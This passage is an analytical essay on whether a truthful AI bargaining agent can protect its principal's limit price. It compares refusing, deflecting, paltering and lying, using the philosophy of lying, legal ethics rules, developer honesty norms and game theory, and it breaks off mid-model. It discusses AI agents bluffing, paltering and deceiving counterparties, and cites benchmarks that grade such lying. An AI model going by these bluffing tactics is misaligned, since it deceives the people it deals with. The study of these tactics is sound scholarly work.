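# Declining to Disclose Versus Lying in Negotiation: Can a Truthful AI Agent Protect Its Reservation Price?

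## What a truthful negotiator may and may not say

In a price negotiation, the buyer and seller each have a reservation price, or limit, which is the worst price they would accept rather than walk away. Negotiators normally keep their limits secret, because a counterpart who knows the limit can push the price right up to it. Many also misstate their limits. People and firms have begun to delegate bargaining to AI agents, which are programs that run on large language models and exchange messages and offers for a principal, the person or firm whose money is at stake. An agent that never asserts what it believes to be false cannot misstate its principal's limit. It can still refuse to answer, keep silent, change the subject or bind itself to a price, but it is an open question how much of the principal's money these alternatives save.

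### The bicycle

Suppose a seller would take as little as $30 for a used bicycle and a buyer would pay up to $80. These limits come from their outside options, meaning what each can do if the talks fail. A dealer down the road will give the seller $30, and a shop sells an equally good bicycle for $80, so neither party has any reason to accept a worse price. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a study of language models that bargain with one another, uses rice as its example. The buyer can get a one-kilogram bag on the open market for $2.00 and the seller can sell one there for $1.00, so both gain by trading with each other at any price in between.

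The gap between the two limits is the surplus, here 80 − 30 = 50 dollars. At a price *p* the buyer gains 80 − *p* and the seller gains *p* − 30. These gains always add up to 50, so the price determines only how the surplus is divided. At 55 each side gains 25, while at 45 the buyer gains 35 and the seller 15. If they fail to agree, both gain nothing, so a bluff risks losing the whole surplus.

Each party's limit is private information, so the other party has to guess it. If the seller learned of the buyer's limit of $80, the seller could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $79, a final price that the buyer can only accept or reject. A buyer who cares only about money would accept and gain one dollar. Similarly, a buyer who learned of the seller's limit of $30 could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer of $31.

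A limit is also hard to prove. Dees and Cramton (1991), in *Shrewd Bargaining on the Moral Frontier*, discuss a lawyer whose client will settle an accident claim for anything over $50,000. They argue that a letter from the client stating that figure would not be reliable evidence if lawyers had to hand over such letters, because clients would write a higher figure and tell their lawyers the real one in secret.

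### Eight replies to one question

The seller now asks the buyer's agent, "What is the most you would pay?" *The economic and interpersonal consequences of deflecting direct questions* (Bitterly and Schweitzer, 2019) considers four ways to respond to a direct and awkward question: answer honestly, deceive, decline to answer, or deflect by asking another question. When haggling, the agent can also say nothing, palter (use true statements to create a false impression), name a price, or announce that it has bound itself to one.

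Which negotiating tactics an honest agent may use depends on its standard of honesty. A *truthful agent* never asserts what it believes to be false, though it may withhold what it knows. A *non-deceptive agent* is a truthful agent that also never tries to create a false belief through true statements or silence.

| Reply | What the agent might say | What it asserts | Truthful agent | Non-deceptive agent |
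|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | "80 dollars." | Its limit, correctly | May | May |
| Lie | "45, at the very most." | Its limit, falsely | May not | May not |
| Refusal | "I don't give out my limit." | Only its own practice | May | May |
| Silence | Nothing | Nothing | May | May, unless it keeps quiet to leave a mistake standing |
| Deflection | "What is the least you would take?" | Nothing | May | May |
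| Paltering | "I saw a bicycle advertised for 45 this morning." (It was a child's bicycle.) | A true fact about something else | May | May not |
| Counter-offer | "I offer 45." | Nothing about its limit | May | May, unless it picks the figure to mislead |
| Announced commitment | "I will not pay more than 45." | Its own plan | May, if it will hold to 45 | May, if it will hold to 45 |

The third column rests on a distinction from the philosophy of language between asserting something and doing something else with words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* illustrates it with two lists. A woman sends her husband out with a shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match what is in the cart, the list is wrong, but if the wife's list doesn't match, the husband has bought the wrong things. Assertions are like the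 detective's list because they are supposed to match how things are. Commands are like the wife's list, and so, roughly, are promises and offers, which set out what the speaker must now do.

A supplement to the encyclopedia's entry on assertion, also titled *Speech Acts*, summarises a full classification of this kind by Kent Bach and Robert Harnish. They group offers with promises, as acts that commit the speaker, and questions with requests and prohibitions. Assertions belong to a third class, utterances that express a belief and invite the hearer to share it.

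On the most common definition, a person lies only if they state something they believe to be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, this means that nobody can lie by leaving something unsaid, unless the parties have agreed beforehand to use silence as a signal. If the bicycle buyer and seller had agreed that no reply means "under 50", a buyer with a limit of 80 would be lying by not replying.

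Deflecting with a question is not lying, for a similar reason. Wharton Executive Education's *The Art of Deflection* (2020) gives the example of a job candidate who is asked "What is the salary range you are looking for?" and replies "What are you prepared to offer?" A question like this is neither true nor false. Refusing to answer is nearly as safe, but a refusal can contain a false claim. "I don't give out my limit" describes the agent's own practice, so it is untrue if the agent gave its limit to the previous seller and intends to do so again.

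### An offer of 45 and a claim about 45

"I offer 45" commits the buyer to paying 45 if the seller accepts. The seller can infer that the buyer's limit is at least 45, since no sensible buyer offers more than they would pay, but not how far above 45 it is. Adding "and I might go higher" would be foolish, but it wouldn't contradict the offer. It would contradict "I cannot go above 45", which is a claim about the limit. If the limit is 80, that claim is false and the agent knows it.

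Dees and Cramton argue that at any given moment there is a truth about what a negotiator would accept, even though negotiators are sometimes unsure of their limits and sometimes change them. If the truth is "I haven't decided", then a firm "I'll take no less than $1000" misrepresents it. This seems a sound reply to the objection that a limit is only an intention that may change, not a fact. It also matters for agents with loose instructions. An agent whose principal said "around 80, perhaps a bit more" would misrepresent those instructions by declaring any exact limit, even 80.

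According to the encyclopedia's entry on speech acts, an offer can indirectly make a claim about the buyer's limit, in the way that "Can you pass the salt?" makes a request, only if the speaker intends the hearer to take it that way and the hearer has some feasible way to tell. Ordinary haggling doesn't meet the second condition. Dees and Cramton cite a theory that negotiators expect each other to open at the best price they could reasonably hope for, and a seller with that expectation has no grounds to hear "I offer 45" as "45 is all I would ever pay". The seller would have grounds if the buyer were an agent that had told everyone it always opens at its limit. The honesty of a low offer therefore depends on a shared convention, though a very widespread one.

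A truthful agent may announce a commitment only if the agent or its principal has already made the exact wording true. "This is my final offer" asserts that no better offer will follow. Leigh Thompson, in *Negotiation Tips*, estimates that about 90 percent of such statements are untrue, and says that a negotiator who knows the offer is not final is a liar. The agent may say "I will not pay more than 45" only if it will walk away from the bicycle at 46. It may say "I *cannot* pay more than 45" only if something prevents it from paying more, such as a principal who has authorised only 45.

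### Where the two standards part

In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues (2021) observed that social norms and laws against defamation, perjury and fraud govern truthfulness among people, and argued that the differences between AI and humans allow more precise standards for AI. They proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", roughly, false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as likely to be false. This category is wider than lying and easier to assess, because a judge need not establish what the system believed or intended. They also included broken promises, so an agent that says it will stop at 45 and then pays 50 may have violated the standard.

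Evans and colleagues also separated narrow truthfulness, which means not stating falsehoods, from a broader kind that also rules out misleading people, and they left the system free to stay silent. The truthful agent described above is held to the standard they call honesty, which is never asserting what one disbelieves. They noted that silence protects a secret only if the system uses it consistently. This practice is known as glomarisation, after the CIA's refusal to confirm or deny anything about the ship *Glomar Explorer*. If a buyer's agent states its limit when the limit is 40 but stays silent when it is 80, an attentive seller can infer from the silence that the limit is high.

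The stricter standard needs a definition of deception. The web page *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes the philosopher Joseph Ellin, who recognises deception by misleading truths, by actions that convey a false impression, and by deliberately withholding information so that someone draws a false conclusion. On this view, withholding information is not deceptive in itself. A seller who hears "I don't give out my limit" knows that something is being withheld and isn't led to believe anything false.

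The hard cases for a non-deceptive agent come when the counterpart voices a mistaken belief. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2016) describes a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate, Claire. The recruiter palters by telling her, truthfully, that more than 100 people sent in résumés. If Claire remarks that there must be many other qualified candidates and the recruiter stays silent, the paper calls this a lie by omission. Philosophers who think a lie requires a statement would call it deception at most. In the bicycle example, the seller might remark that a student surely can't pay more than 50. A truthful agent may let that pass, but a non-deceptive agent should say that it won't comment on whether its limit is higher or lower. It then loses the benefit of the seller's mistake but still doesn't reveal its limit of 80.

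Ordinary negotiation advice comes close to this line. Harvard's Program on Negotiation tells negotiators never to reveal a hopelessly weak outside option. If asked about it, they should reply, truthfully, that they have several things in progress but would rather keep to the present deal for now. A negotiator with decent alternatives who says this is politely refusing to answer. The reply may also be true for someone who has one poor alternative and has barely started on another, but it is hard to see why that person would give it except to suggest something better.

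Researchers who grade AI agents draw the line between truthfulness and lying in different places. Miceli-Barone and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 4, on which 0 is an outright lie, 1 is misleading but technically true, and 2 is withholding information without lying. Their truthful agent must score at least 1, and their non-deceptive agent at least 2. *AI-LIEDAR* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls an agent truthful only if it reveals all relevant information, and counts both concealment and changing the subject as partial lies. Under that rule, the bicycle buyer's agent tells a partial lie when it declines to reveal its 80-dollar limit. The rule makes more sense for the paper's own scenarios, in which the agent knows about something like a fault in the car it is selling, and silence may leave the customer with a bad car. Hiding the buyer's limit doesn't change the seller's bicycle or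 30-dollar alternative. Because the definitions differ, a rate of "lying" from one study can't be compared directly with a rate from the other.

*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating language models, instructs the buyer never to reveal its reservation price in a message to the counterpart. An agent can obey that instruction by refusing to answer or by lying, so a rule about secrecy does not by itself require honesty.

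### Three surpluses to compare

Suppose three versions of the buyer's agent have equal bargaining skill but follow different rules. The first may lie. The second may not lie but may withhold information: it can refuse to answer, stay silent, deflect, make offers and announce commitments that it will keep. The third must answer every question truthfully. Let *L*, *W* and *A* be the average shares of the surplus that the three agents, in that order, win for their principals over many bicycles and sellers, counting failed deals as zero. Then *W* − *A* is the share that withholding protects, and *L* − *W* is the share the principal loses because the agent may not lie. A truthful agent willing to palter may do better than *W*, so its results need separate treatment.

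In an invented example, a buyer will pay at most $80. If the buyer's agent discloses this limit, the seller demands $79 and the buyer gains $1. If the agent withholds it, the price settles at the midpoint of $55 and the buyer gains $25. If the agent lies that its maximum is $45 and the seller believes it, they agree on $45 and the buyer gains $35. Withholding therefore saves the buyer $24 compared with disclosing, and the ban on lying costs the buyer $10.

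Real figures could be quite different, because each of the three results depends on what the seller believes about the agent. A seller who expects buyers to lie will ignore "45, at the very most", and then the liar does no better than the agent that withholds. If the seller's limit were 50, a false ceiling of 45 would block a deal worth a combined 30 dollars to the two of them, unless the liar raised its offer and so revealed the lie. A seller who knows that the agent never lies may take its refusal as a sign of a high limit, which pulls *W* down toward *A*. But that knowledge can also help the truthful agent, because when its limit really is 40, it can say so and the seller will believe it.

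## Whether misstating a limit counts as a lie: law, ethics and the rules for AI

The comparison between a lying agent and a truthful one assumes that an agent with a limit of 80 lies when it says "I cannot go above 45." Some philosophers disagree. They argue that when all negotiators expect each other to misstate their limits, nobody offers such a statement as true or takes it as true. On that view, a truthful agent could state any false limit, and the ban on lying would not disadvantage its principal.

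### Business as poker

The argument goes back to Albert Carr's 1968 essay "Is Business Bluffing Ethical?" Charles Sherwood's *A Lie Is a Lie* (2021), a long attack on the idea, describes Carr as holding that business has its own code of ethics, that the law sets the rules of the game, and that by a ritual convention negotiators don't owe each other the truth. Carr's model was poker, where a player with a weak hand may bet as if it were strong.

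Poker players mostly bluff without words, which weakens Carr's analogy. *Second Thoughts About Bluffing*, by the philosopher Thomas Carson (1993), points out that they raise the stakes on a bad hand or look pleased at a bad card, neither of which is a false statement. The bicycle buyer can do the same by opening at 45 with a straight face. A truthful agent can already do that, so the analogy gives it no new options. To show that misstating a limit isn't lying, the analogy would need a game in which people say false things out loud and still don't lie.

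### Carson's warranty of truth

Carson tried to show that negotiation is such a game. In his example, a house seller tells a buyer that $90,000 is absolutely the lowest acceptable price, while knowing that $80,000 would be acceptable. The seller's statement fits the dictionary definition of a lie, which is a deliberate false statement intended to deceive.

Carson thinks the dictionaries are wrong. Suppose a witness denies under oath being at the scene of a crime, even though a video camera recorded everything and the witness knows the jury will see the film. The witness neither intends nor expects to deceive anyone, yet is surely lying. For Carson, the statement is a lie because the witness *warrants* it, that is, guarantees its truth. Speakers ordinarily give this guarantee without mentioning it, which is why "It's true that the sky is blue" adds nothing to "The sky is blue".

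In some settings, speakers don't guarantee that what they say is true. Players of the board game Risk announce false intentions to each other, and on Carson's definition they aren't lying. He argues that, for the same reason, statements about one's negotiating position are rarely lies "in this society." In a 1982 paper with Richard Wokutch and Kent Murrmann, he had instead held that misstating one's position is lying, though usually permissible.

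The change matters a great deal for a truthful agent, which could justify bluffing only with an argument that bluffing is not a lie, rather than that it is a permissible one. Carson's is the best-known argument of that kind.

His evidence for the missing guarantee seems thin, however. He relies on Dees and Cramton's finding that people and lawyers' professional rules generally condone deception about settlement preferences while condemning deception about facts such as the condition of the goods. But tolerating a false statement doesn't show that the speaker never vouched for it. People also condone telling a host that the soup was delicious, and most of them would still call that a white lie.

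The guarantee also depends on who is speaking. If a firm advertises that its buying agent never lies, or the agent tells the seller so, this restores the guarantee that haggling is supposed to cancel. The agent's false "45, at the very most" is then a lie even on Carson's definition. It is also a lie on an older, more lenient definition that Carson finds in Kant's early lectures on ethics, which counted a false statement as a lie only if the speaker had expressly led others to expect the truth. An agent with a reputation for honesty roughly meets that condition.

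Carson held that misstating a limit is usually permissible only if the negotiator has good reason to think the other side is misstating theirs, and that a negotiator may not assume this about a counterpart who makes no claims about their position. A seller's polite refusal to discuss limits therefore does not justify the buyer in bluffing. Carson also knew of "no serious argument" for thinking it wrong to withhold one's bargaining position.

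### Does anyone agree to hear lies?

Sherwood reads Carr's and Carson's arguments as both resting on tacit consent, the idea that everyone who bargains has accepted that they may lie and be lied to. He tests this with a story about Zach, who sells pharmaceutical packaging machines and whose boss is desperate to place the first one. When a customer, Abe, asks for a discount, Zach replies that other customers are interested and that his boss absolutely forbids discounts. They settle on 20 percent off.

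Sherwood argues that if the consent were real, Zach could state it openly without changing anything. He would tell Abe that his boss won't allow a discount and add that this may or may not be true. But that would tell Abe nothing, and Abe would sensibly ask him to drop the talk and name a price. Zach mentions his boss only because he hopes Abe will believe him, at least a little, so he can't also claim that they both understood his words as empty.

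Alan Strudler (2023), in *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, defends bluffing but thinks this objection goes too far. He argues that people can coherently agree to be lied to. In the parlour game Liar, Liar, players score points by telling each other false stories about their lives, and anyone who complained about a lie would look ridiculous. If a friend warns you that one thing they say in the next five minutes will be false, you can accept the warning and still fall for the lie, because you don't know which statement it is.

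That seems right about parlour games but less convincing about limits, because the supposed convention applies to only one topic. A seller who knows the convention can tell exactly which of the buyer's statements to discount.

Strudler agrees with Sherwood that negotiators don't consent to being lied to. Someone who goes to a car dealer hasn't agreed to the dealer's lies, just as someone who accepts a lift from a friend who sometimes drives drunk hasn't agreed to drunk driving. He replaces consent with *assumption of risk*, which requires that a person take the risk knowingly and voluntarily, and that it be fair to leave the risk with them. His example is a puritan who joins a poker game after announcing that nobody may lie to him. The puritan hasn't consented to being lied to, but he knew what the others would do and can't expect them to change the game for him.

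This may be a good defence of human car dealers, but a truthful agent can't use it, because Strudler calls the statements lies throughout and argues only that some lies are acceptable.

Strudler also argues that such lies can be useful, and gives the example of a taxi driver in Madrid. He had about ten boxes to move from a hotel to an apartment. The driver said there were far too many, and kept saying so even when Strudler offered to pay extra. Strudler paid the fare on the meter, sent him away and rented a car. He realized that the claim had been an opening move only when the driver said in exasperation that there was no reasoning with him. He now reads the driver's false claim as a truthful signal that the trip would be expensive.

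The example is odd because the signal failed. The driver lost a fare and the passenger had to find another car, although "That will cost you double" would have conveyed the same message truthfully. In *Deception and Mutual Trust*, Dees and Cramton (1995) replied to an earlier version of the argument. They wrote that if two skilled negotiators correctly decode each other's false statements, nobody has deceived anybody. But real signals are noisy, and they compared the problem to interpreting an inflated letter of recommendation.

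Dees and Cramton excuse some bluffing on other grounds. They hold that the obligation to avoid a regrettable practice weakens when people in that setting have no reasonable grounds to trust one another and holding back alone would expose a person to significant extra costs or risks. They still call the practice regrettable, meaning that the world would be better with less of it. Sherwood objects that this lets people lie before anyone has lied to them. Dees and Cramton answered a similar charge from Strudler by saying that the excuse covers only matters that law and custom don't yet control, including limits. They expected such matters to become fewer, and pointed to no-haggle car dealers and to third parties that tell buyers what the dealer paid.

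### Buyers who don't know the game

Even if professionals expect each other to misstate their limits, an agent that bargains with the public will meet people who don't know this convention. Carson conceded this in a later reply to another defender of bluffing. He wrote that it is simply false that everyone who negotiates endorses misstated limits, and gave the example of a naive adolescent buying a used car. Strudler also makes an exception for naive negotiators, because they don't meet his first condition.

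Sherwood adds that people can know about a practice without accepting it. A commuter whose route runs through a dangerous neighbourhood hasn't agreed to be mugged. Sherwood allows that a tourist who chooses to haggle in a bazaar may have consented, if grudgingly, but he doesn't extend this to someone who needs housing, food or a way to get to work, or to a manager whose job includes negotiating. Many deals also affect people who take no part in the negotiation. If Abe pays too much for his packaging machine, patients and taxpayers will probably pay more for medicines.

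Some survey evidence suggests that ordinary people are relaxed about this kind of lie. In 2002 Vincent-Wayne Mitchell and Joseph Chan asked British consumers to rate 50 kinds of questionable behaviour, six of which involved lying. Sherwood reports that respondents thought lying about one's finances while negotiating for a new car was less wrong than any of the other lies except giving a false age to get a pint of beer. The sample was small, with 240 questionnaires. More importantly, the question was about a customer lying to a car dealer, and the same customers might not accept lies from the dealer or the dealer's software.

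Strudler's condition that people take the risk *knowingly* looks hard to meet when an AI agent does the bargaining. A buyer who types questions into a shop's chat window may expect it to report facts, as a price list does. If the shop hides that the buyer is bargaining with an AI, the buyer may expect a salesperson's bluffs but can't know what rules the agent follows or how many thousands of negotiations its maker has trained it on. The agent usually can't tell an experienced dealer from a first-time buyer by a few lines of text, so it can't safely reserve its bluffs for people who expect them.

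### What American lawyers may say

Lawyers have a written version of the convention. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which most states have adopted in some form. Rule 4.1(a) forbids a lawyer representing a client to knowingly make a false statement of material fact or law to a third person. The official comments narrow the rule. According to the text in Kansas Courts' *Transactions with Persons other than Clients*, a lawyer must be truthful but generally has no duty to inform the other side of relevant facts. Comment 2 adds that, under generally accepted conventions in negotiation, people ordinarily don't take estimates of price or value, or a party's intentions as to an acceptable settlement, as statements of material fact.

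In Formal Opinion 06-439, issued in 2006, the ABA's ethics committee applied the rule to mediation in which a mediator carries messages between parties in separate rooms. Ezel's *ABA Formal Opinion 06-439*, a legal-information site's summary, explains that the committee kept the same standard as in any other negotiation. A lawyer may understate a client's bottom line or overstate the strength of a position, but may not invent evidence or misstate costs, and must take care not to phrase a position so that it becomes a false claim of fact.

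The invented sentences below show how narrow the gap can be. All of them are untrue, and the truth is in brackets.

| A lawyer may ordinarily say | A lawyer may not say |
|---|---|
| "My client won't pay more than $50,000." (She would pay $80,000.) | "My client's board voted against paying more than $50,000." (It approved $80,000.) |
| "We need $100,000 to settle." (They would take $60,000.) | "My client lost $100,000 in wages." (He lost $60,000.) |
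| "We have a very strong case." (The lawyer has doubts.) | "We have an eyewitness." (There is none.) |
| "This claim is worth $50,000 to us at most." (They value it at more.) | "The insurance policy pays $50,000 at most." (It pays $200,000.) |
| "I won't sell the licence for under $70,000." (The owner would.) | "Another company has offered us $70,000." (It offered $40,000.) |

Ezel's summary of a 2015 California opinion makes the same distinction between an overstated settlement demand and a false wage figure or policy limit. On the last row, the Practising Law Institute's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"* warns that a lawyer negotiating for a licensor may not misrepresent the size of an offer. Carson describes experiencing a cruder version of this trick. After he and his wife made a low bid on a used car, a second salesman across the nearly empty showroom dialled a telephone.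 The phone on their salesman's desk rang, and he began an eager conversation with a "Mr. Smith" who wanted the same car.

US labour law makes a similar distinction. Carson reads a 1956 Supreme Court case, *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing*, as requiring honesty in labour negotiations about anything objectively verifiable, such as whether a company can pay higher wages, but not about a party's intentions. This is close to the difference between saying "I *will* not pay more than 45" and saying "I *cannot* pay more than 45".

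Silence isn't always safe for lawyers either. According to the law firm McGuireWoods' digest of the ABA opinion, states have punished lawyers who settled a case without disclosing that their client had died. The comment to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* treats some partly true but misleading statements, and some omissions, as misrepresentations. These examples don't make it risky to refuse to state a limit, because refusing conceals no fact about the case and leaves no false belief about it uncorrected.

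### Why the lawyers' exemption doesn't carry over

Comment 2 explains a rule about which falsehoods a state bar will discipline, so it doesn't establish Carson's point that a statement about a limit asserts nothing if nobody takes it as a statement of fact. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 4.1 Truthfulness in Statements to Others* contrasts a stated settlement position with "a specific, verifiable false claim". It is sensible for a disciplinary body to punish only the second, since it can hardly prove what a client would secretly have accepted. But the lack of punishment doesn't make a false claim about a limit true, or show that the lawyer didn't hope the other side would believe it.

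The exemption does not rest on consent either. Ezel reports that the committee rejected the argument that parties who agree to mediation have implicitly agreed to some deception. Parties cannot waive the protection of Rule 4.1, either explicitly or implicitly.

The convention is vague even among lawyers. *A Reminder About Ethics in Negotiations*, an article for practitioners, criticizes Comment 2 for never explaining what the generally accepted conventions are, where a lawyer should look for them, or whether it matters that everyone in the negotiation follows the same ones. Hope Todd, in a column for the D.C. Bar, mentions a study in which many respondents failed to identify a material fact in a negotiation. If people within one profession can get this wrong, an agent that trades with strangers is unlikely to know which convention a stranger has in mind.

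An AI agent's limit may also be easier to check than a client's private thoughts, because the principal's instruction, "Pay up to 80", is probably recorded in a log. If the agent falsely says "My instructions stop at 45", that looks more like the misreported board vote than like ordinary posturing.

Lawyers may not bluff about a client's limit when a judge mediates the settlement. The ABA treats such a judge as a court, to which no lawyer may knowingly make a false statement of fact. If the judge asks how much the client has authorised, the law firm CMM LLP explains, the lawyer might decline to answer but may not answer falsely. A truthful agent follows the same rule, and lawyers evidently still settle cases under it. Their position is somewhat easier than the agent's, though, because a judge isn't the opponent and doesn't gain from knowing the limit.

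### What developers ask of their models

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes how it wants them to think and behave. Under the constitution, Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, and this covers false impressions created on purpose with true statements. That is close to the non-deceptive standard. Claude may still openly decline to answer. In a negotiation, which is one of the document's examples, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party without representing that party's interests.

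These norms and the negotiation example seem to rule out stating a false limit, even when the principal has requested it. Another passage applies the norms only to sincere assertions, so role-play at a user's request isn't lying. A defender of bluffing might cite that passage, but the seller of a bicycle hasn't asked for role-play.

OpenAI's rule was narrower. Under the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, a model should by default not mislead *the user*, either by making false statements or by withholding material information. A seller on the other side of a negotiation isn't the user, so that wording doesn't settle whether the model may bluff on the user's behalf. OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026.

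In the same month, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had been asking law firms how its agents should negotiate, according to Johan Colliander's *AI ska förhandla din lön* (2026) on the Swedish business site Realtid. Two people with knowledge of the company's thinking told the newspaper that Anthropic wanted to understand how lawyers push for their clients while respecting a reasonable outcome. Anthropic declined to comment. *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that the company is studying "negotiation norms" for models that bargain with one another, including how often an agent should check with its user. The company wants agents to be sceptical of their counterparts without becoming paranoid.

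One idea was for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow, which Colliander compares to a power of attorney. Neither account mentions bluffing about limits, but the question will be hard to avoid because lawyers' norms include Comment 2. If Anthropic adopted all of those norms, its agents could tell counterparts things that its constitution appears to forbid. The rule for judges might be more useful to borrow.

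### Bargaining without the convention

An agent that can't rely on the bluffing convention should treat stating a false limit as a lie. It can still discount what the seller says about the seller's own limit, as an experienced buyer would, and ask for a price instead. But it can't answer a suspected bluff with one of its own, even where Carson or Dees and Cramton would excuse a person who did.

The agent could try to create the convention for itself by announcing at the start that it doesn't guarantee anything it says about its limit. Saying "45, at the very most" would then arguably not be a lie, because the agent has openly declined to vouch for the figure. But, as with Zach's disclaimer, the seller would have no more reason to believe the figure than if the agent had said nothing. The agent would also have to repeat the warning to every new counterpart and hope that they understood it.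 It could instead say "I don't give out my limit", which is shorter and needs no warning.

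## Bargaining theory when claims cannot be checked: silence does as well as lying

An agent that is not allowed to claim falsely that it can pay "45, at the very most" loses something only if the seller would have believed the claim. Economists call such a statement *cheap talk* because the speaker gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody and nobody can check it. Their models usually assume that each side knows the other's incentive to lie. Under that assumption, an agent that lies when bargaining over the price of a single good does no better than one that keeps quiet.

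### One price, take it or leave it

Suppose again that the bicycle seller's limit is 30 and the buyer's is 80. The seller doesn't know the buyer's limit and thinks it equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer at a price *p*. The buyer accepts if their limit is at least *p*, which has probability (100 − *p*)/100, and the seller then earns *p* − 30. The seller's expected profit is

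(*p* − 30)(100 − *p*)/100.

This is zero at 30 and 100, and highest at the midpoint, 65. If the buyer's agent says nothing, the buyer pays 65 and gains 15.

The table shows what happens if the agent speaks before the seller names the price. It assumes a buyer accepts a price equal to their limit.

| What the buyer's agent does | What the seller then believes about the limit | Price | Buyer gains | Seller gains |
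|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | Anywhere from 0 to 100 | 65 | 15 | 35 |
| Says "80", and the seller believes it | It is 80 | 80 | 0 | 50 |
| Says "50", and the seller believes it | It is 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Says "50", as every other buyer does | Anywhere from 0 to 100 | 65 | 15 | 35 |

The last row applies when the seller is experienced. If claiming a limit of 50 brings the price down to 50, every buyer with a higher limit will claim it. The seller then learns nothing from the claim and goes back to charging 65, so the liar gains 15, the same as the silent agent.

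A buyer who withholds their limit gets 30 percent of the 50-dollar surplus, and one who fully discloses it gets nothing. A buyer who lies gets 60 percent from a seller who believes the lie and 30 percent from one who doesn't. If a fraction *q* of sellers believe it, the liar gains an average of 15 + 15*q* dollars. The ban on lying therefore costs this buyer 15*q* dollars, which is nothing if no seller believes the lie and $3.75 if a quarter of them do. Falsely claiming a limit of $50 would also end the talks with a seller who believed it and whose own limit was $55, though that seller would have offered a silent buyer the bicycle at $77.50.

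Private limits still prevent some mutually beneficial sales in this example. Buyers with limits between 30 and 65 don't get a bicycle, although the seller would have been willing to sell them one for less than 65. A buyer whose limit really is 50 can say so, but the seller can't tell that buyer from one who is lying.

### Why the seller stops listening

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a test for when a listener should believe a claim that has no direct effect on either side's payoff. The speaker should want the listener to believe the claim if it is true but not if it is false. In the paper's example, a company called Rayco is deciding whether to give Sally a demanding job or an easy one. If the easy job bores able people and the demanding one makes less able people miserable, Sally has no reason to lie about her ability and Rayco can believe her. If the demanding job pays so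 well that everyone wants it, Rayco learns nothing from her claim to high ability.

A buyer's claim to have a low limit fails the test in the same way, because every buyer wants the seller to believe it. Game theorists call the result a *babbling equilibrium*. The speaker has no reason to say anything informative because the listener ignores the talk, and the listener is right to ignore it because it is uninformative.

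Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026) proved a general version in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* for a seller with one good who talks with one buyer and then posts a price. However many messages and rounds of talk the two use, any equilibrium has a counterpart in which nobody learns anything from the talk and each side earns the same as in the original. Some messages may still affect the price. For example, a buyer who would pay nothing can say so, and the seller may then stop trying to make a sale, but this doesn't change what either side earns because no sale was possible.

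One of their examples shows how a sensible arrangement fails. A buyer's limit is $100 with probability 5 percent, $50 with probability 30 percent and $10 with probability 65 percent. The seller's cost is $40 with probability 40 percent and otherwise zero. If the two don't talk, the seller charges $50 at either cost. On average, the seller then earns $11.90 and the buyer $2.50.

The buyer now proposes a code. "A" means the buyer's limit is either 100 or 10, and "B" means it is 50. After "A", the seller will charge 100 if the cost is 40 and 10 if the cost is zero. After "B", the seller will charge 50. If buyers followed the code, the seller would average $15.60 and the buyer $2.70, and no worthwhile trade would fail. But a buyer with a limit of 50 gains nothing by saying "B". Saying "A" gives that buyer a 60 percent chance of paying 10 instead of 50, which is worth $24 on average. The seller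 can work this out and so ignores the code.

Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser note that the code would work if the buyer could guarantee to follow it. A truthful agent with a limit of 50 can't say "My limit is either 100 or 10", so a seller who could verify the agent's honesty would have something close to that guarantee. But the seller would get most of the benefit, gaining $3.70 on average while the buyer gains 20 cents.

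### Whether the seller can punish silence

Silence does as well as lying only if the seller treats a silent buyer as an ordinary one. If every other buyer says "50", silence is unusual, and standard equilibrium theory puts few restrictions on what the seller may infer from it. The seller could conclude that only a buyer with a very high limit would refuse to answer. A truthful agent with a limit of 80 can't avoid that suspicion by saying "50", as a liar could.

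Farrell and Rabin argue that such inferences can be logically consistent and still absurd. In their "right-to-silence game", Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. She would most like Rayco to hire her as a manager before she reveals which one. In one equilibrium she reveals it anyway, but only because Rayco interprets every possible reply, including "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks. People who share a language don't misunderstand each other like that, so Farrell and Rabin think she would refuse to say and get the manager's job.

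Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser are less confident that a buyer can opt out. In an example with two goods, the seller asks which one the buyer values more and says that silence will be treated as the answer "Good 1". Silence then brings the same prices as answering "Good 1", so no buyer can gain by keeping quiet, and the seller's threat works. Compared with no communication, the question raises the seller's average profit from $335 to $339 and cuts the buyer's average surplus from $15 to $11.

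For a question about a single limit, Farrell and Rabin's view looks more plausible, provided the agent refuses to answer regardless of its limit. The buyers behind such agents have the same range of limits as other buyers, so 65 is still the seller's most profitable price. A seller who charged them 90 out of suspicion would expect to earn (90 − 30) × 10/100 = 6 dollars from each, instead of 12.25. The argument weakens if the seller knows the agent is truthful, because an agent with a low limit then has a good reason to reveal it. This begins *unraveling*, the process by which the other side comes to read silence as bad news.

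### Protecting a limit with sealed offers

The buyer in these examples can influence the price only by talking. In most haggling both sides make offers, and a truthful agent can protect its limit by offering less than it would pay. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, a 1983 paper by Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson, gives the standard model, a *double auction* in which the buyer submits a sealed bid and the seller a sealed ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise they don't trade.

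Suppose the seller's limit *c* and the buyer's limit *v* are each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and each side knows only its own. Suppose also that the buyer's bid and the seller's ask each rise linearly with that side's limit, where *H* is the highest possible bid and *M* is the lowest possible ask.

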